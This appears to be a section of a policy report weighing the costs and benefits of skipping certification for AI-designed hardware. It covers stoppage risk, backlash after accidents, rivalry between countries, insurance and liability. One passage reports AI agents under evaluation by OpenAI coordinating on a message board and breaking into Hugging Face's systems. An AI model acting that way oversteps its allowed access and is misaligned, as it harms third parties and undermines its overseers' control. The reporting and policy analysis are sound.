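Skipping certification may also benefit one developer while most of the expected loss falls on others. Suppose 199 developers certify their designs and one does not. That developer saves four years and adds about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a ten-year stoppage for everyone. Its own expected loss is only about 15 days, but the total across all 200 developers is about eight years. Each developer therefore has a reason to skip certification even when the industry as a whole would lose time.

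### What faster progress changes

If technology advanced ten times as fast, a four-year certification delay would mean losing 40 years of progress at the old pace, and a ten-year stoppage would mean losing 100. Both losses grow tenfold, so speed alone does not change which is larger.

But faster progress would also put more designs at risk at once. If a class of hardware gained 200 uncertified designs in a decade instead of 20, the chance of a stoppage in the example would rise from about 10 per cent to 63 per cent. Faster production would raise it further, because a rare fault shows up sooner when thousands of copies are running.

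Engineering would probably speed up more than politics. An AI system might redesign a broken part in a day, but inquiries, elections and legal notice periods would still take as long as before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a Covid vaccine. The US drug regulator held a key meeting almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice. A month's delay matters much more when the next version of a product is ready in two months than when development takes ten years.

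Certification could become faster, which would weaken the case for skipping it. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports remarks by Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer. The NRC was also improving its management and rewriting its rules, so AI may not account for all of the time saved. Still, saving months is substantial when a construction permit takes about 18 months to review. If AI cut a four-year approval to one year, skipping approval would save only one year. With 100 designs, a stoppage of just under three years would then cancel the gain.

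### Why an accident might cause a backlash

A few AI systems might design most new hardware, so the same mistake could appear in hundreds of products. This can make a first accident less likely. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance that 100 designs all share a fatal flaw, and otherwise none has it. The chance of any accident is then at most 0.5 per cent, compared with up to 39 per cent if each design independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. But if an accident did happen, regulators would have good reason to suspend every product the same AI system had designed. They would have to check each design before allowing it back into use, which could take years.

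Engineers already use AI to optimise reactor cores and study how materials behave under radiation. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) warn that AI could introduce unexpected kinds of failure while eroding the skills of the operators and regulators who would need to notice them. They cite the industry saying that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere", and link periods of falling investment directly to accidents. The American and Chinese cases suggest this overstates the effect of accidents, though it describes Germany's response to Fukushima well.

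Many people also distrust AI, and might blame it for an accident caused by an ordinary design error. Skipping certification would make that reaction harder to answer, because the maker could not point to an independent review and would have to explain why officials had waived a check that might have caught the fault.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan give another reason a response might be too broad. They prefer investment in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, but this requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to provide money. A president acting alone can impose sweeping restrictions on AI companies, which looks attractive when ordinary policymaking is slow. They are writing about misuse of AI models, but a president under pressure after a hardware accident might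 act the same way.

Emergency restrictions do not always last. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

### Why governments might end a stoppage quickly

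International rivalry is probably the biggest obstacle to a long stoppage. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. By the same arithmetic, a country that stopped growing for ten years would end up with about a thousandth of its rival's output, which no government would knowingly accept. But this comparison exaggerates the stakes for any single class of hardware, because the rest of the economy would keep growing.

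The same pressure encourages governments to skip certification. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if one country waived building permits and grew as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to develop advanced AI but win the industrial race that follows, because they may be able to reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules.

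Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for countries to compete by lowering safety standards, because the harm from an accident falls mainly on the country that allowed it. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and that a backlash badly limited nuclear power in many places. Nuclear power is a useful precedent, but it offered only a modest advantage over coal and gas. If AI-designed industry offered an overwhelming advantage, governments might tolerate more accidents.

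Developers could also move. Binder expects the factories to go to a neighboring state if one American state bans the robots, and to a country that accepts them if every state does. Moving abroad works better for factories than for aircraft, because each country decides which aircraft may fly there, as China did when it grounded the MAX. An accident abroad can also lead to shutdowns at home, as when Germany closed reactors after Fukushima.

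AI could considerably shorten diagnosis and repair after an accident, but this would help less than it seems because a governor who fears losing an election may not agree to a restart any sooner.

Better testing could prevent the accident. AI could simulate thousands of failures before a machine enters use, whether or not a regulator requires it. If this cut the accident rate of uncertified designs from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, the expected loss in the example with 100 designs and a ten-year stoppage would fall from 3.5 years to less than six months. But a simulation includes only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to model. An AI system that both designs and checks a machine may also miss the same fault twice, much as de Havilland misread its own fatigue test.

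### The break-in at Hugging Face

The closest recent test of how American politicians respond to an AI failure involved software. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports evidence from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

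A month before the break-in, Congress had been considering looser rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The mood then changed quickly:

- **23 July.** House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
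- **3 September.** Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reported on a bill from one Democrat and one Republican to set security standards for AI agents.
- **10 September.** Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI. That week Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, as ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) recounts.
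- **16 September.** Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits.

By 4 December, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models and none would override stronger state laws. One comes from Representative Lori Trahan, who had worked on the June draft.

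Opinion in Congress therefore shifted within six months, but the law did not change. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, and the three December bills were still only proposals. One argument against a pause was rivalry with China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst told the September hearing. Senator Ruben Gallego replied that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, was unlikely to let AI agents operate unchecked.

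The case is limited evidence about hardware because the break-in was not a fatal accident and was not Congress's only concern. The campaign groups also cited whistleblowers, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned that September over what he saw as irresponsible development. Congress would also matter less after an air crash or a reactor accident, because existing law lets the FAA ground an aircraft and the NRC order a reactor to shut down. A stoppage could therefore begin within days even if new legislation took years.

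### Between full certification and none

**Staged deployment** starts with a few machines and adds more as the first ones prove reliable. This limits the number of people at risk and usually reveals common faults, but it can easily miss rare ones. If a fault causes an accident once in 100,000 flights, a trial of 10,000 flights has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. Faults that come with age also take a long time to appear. The first Comet to break up from fatigue had been flying for well over a year, whereas the tank at Farnborough reproduced the failure within weeks. A sensible programme would therefore run accelerated tests alongside the first machines and ensure that those machines always have more use behind them than the rest of the fleet.

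Remote test sites let developers find faults where few people could be hurt, which may be one reason the SL-1 explosion in Idaho caused so little backlash. Such sites suit reactors and rockets better than self-driving cars, which have to be trained to handle traffic.

Insurance can make a developer pay for risks it would otherwise ignore. Suppose a company worth $100 million has a design with a 0.5 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $500,000. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. If the law required full insurance, a fair premium would be $50 million. Testing that cut the risk to 0.05 per cent would lower the premium by $45 million, which gives the company a strong reason to test.

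*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm in practice. Insurance can also make companies careless, because somebody else pays for the damage. Insurers counter this by inspecting customers, making them pay part of any loss, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover the riskiest. They do not always succeed. Some have underpriced policies to win customers, and others have encouraged box-ticking or helped customers hide information.

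Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, since customers cannot punish the company by going elsewhere. He proposes that the leading AI developers be required to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but American nuclear companies did something similar after Three Mile Island, when they set up INPO to inspect one another. Joint ownership also addresses the risk that one developer poses to the other 199, because all of them would share the cost of a careless member.

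Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators at the September hearing to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a victim can win in court without proving that the company was careless. A similar rule for uncertified hardware would make insurers take the risk seriously, but neither liability nor ordinary insurance would compensate other developers for years lost to a stoppage.

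**Incident reporting** could limit how many machines are shut down after an accident. Senator Andy Kim complained at the same hearing that many incidents involving AI agents may never become public. Verma and Williams want everyone in the nuclear sector to declare where they have used AI, and propose a global observatory to track its use. For hardware, each declaration could name the AI system and version that produced a part. If a pump failed, regulators could find the other machines that might share its fault and stop only those, instead of everything that AI had designed.
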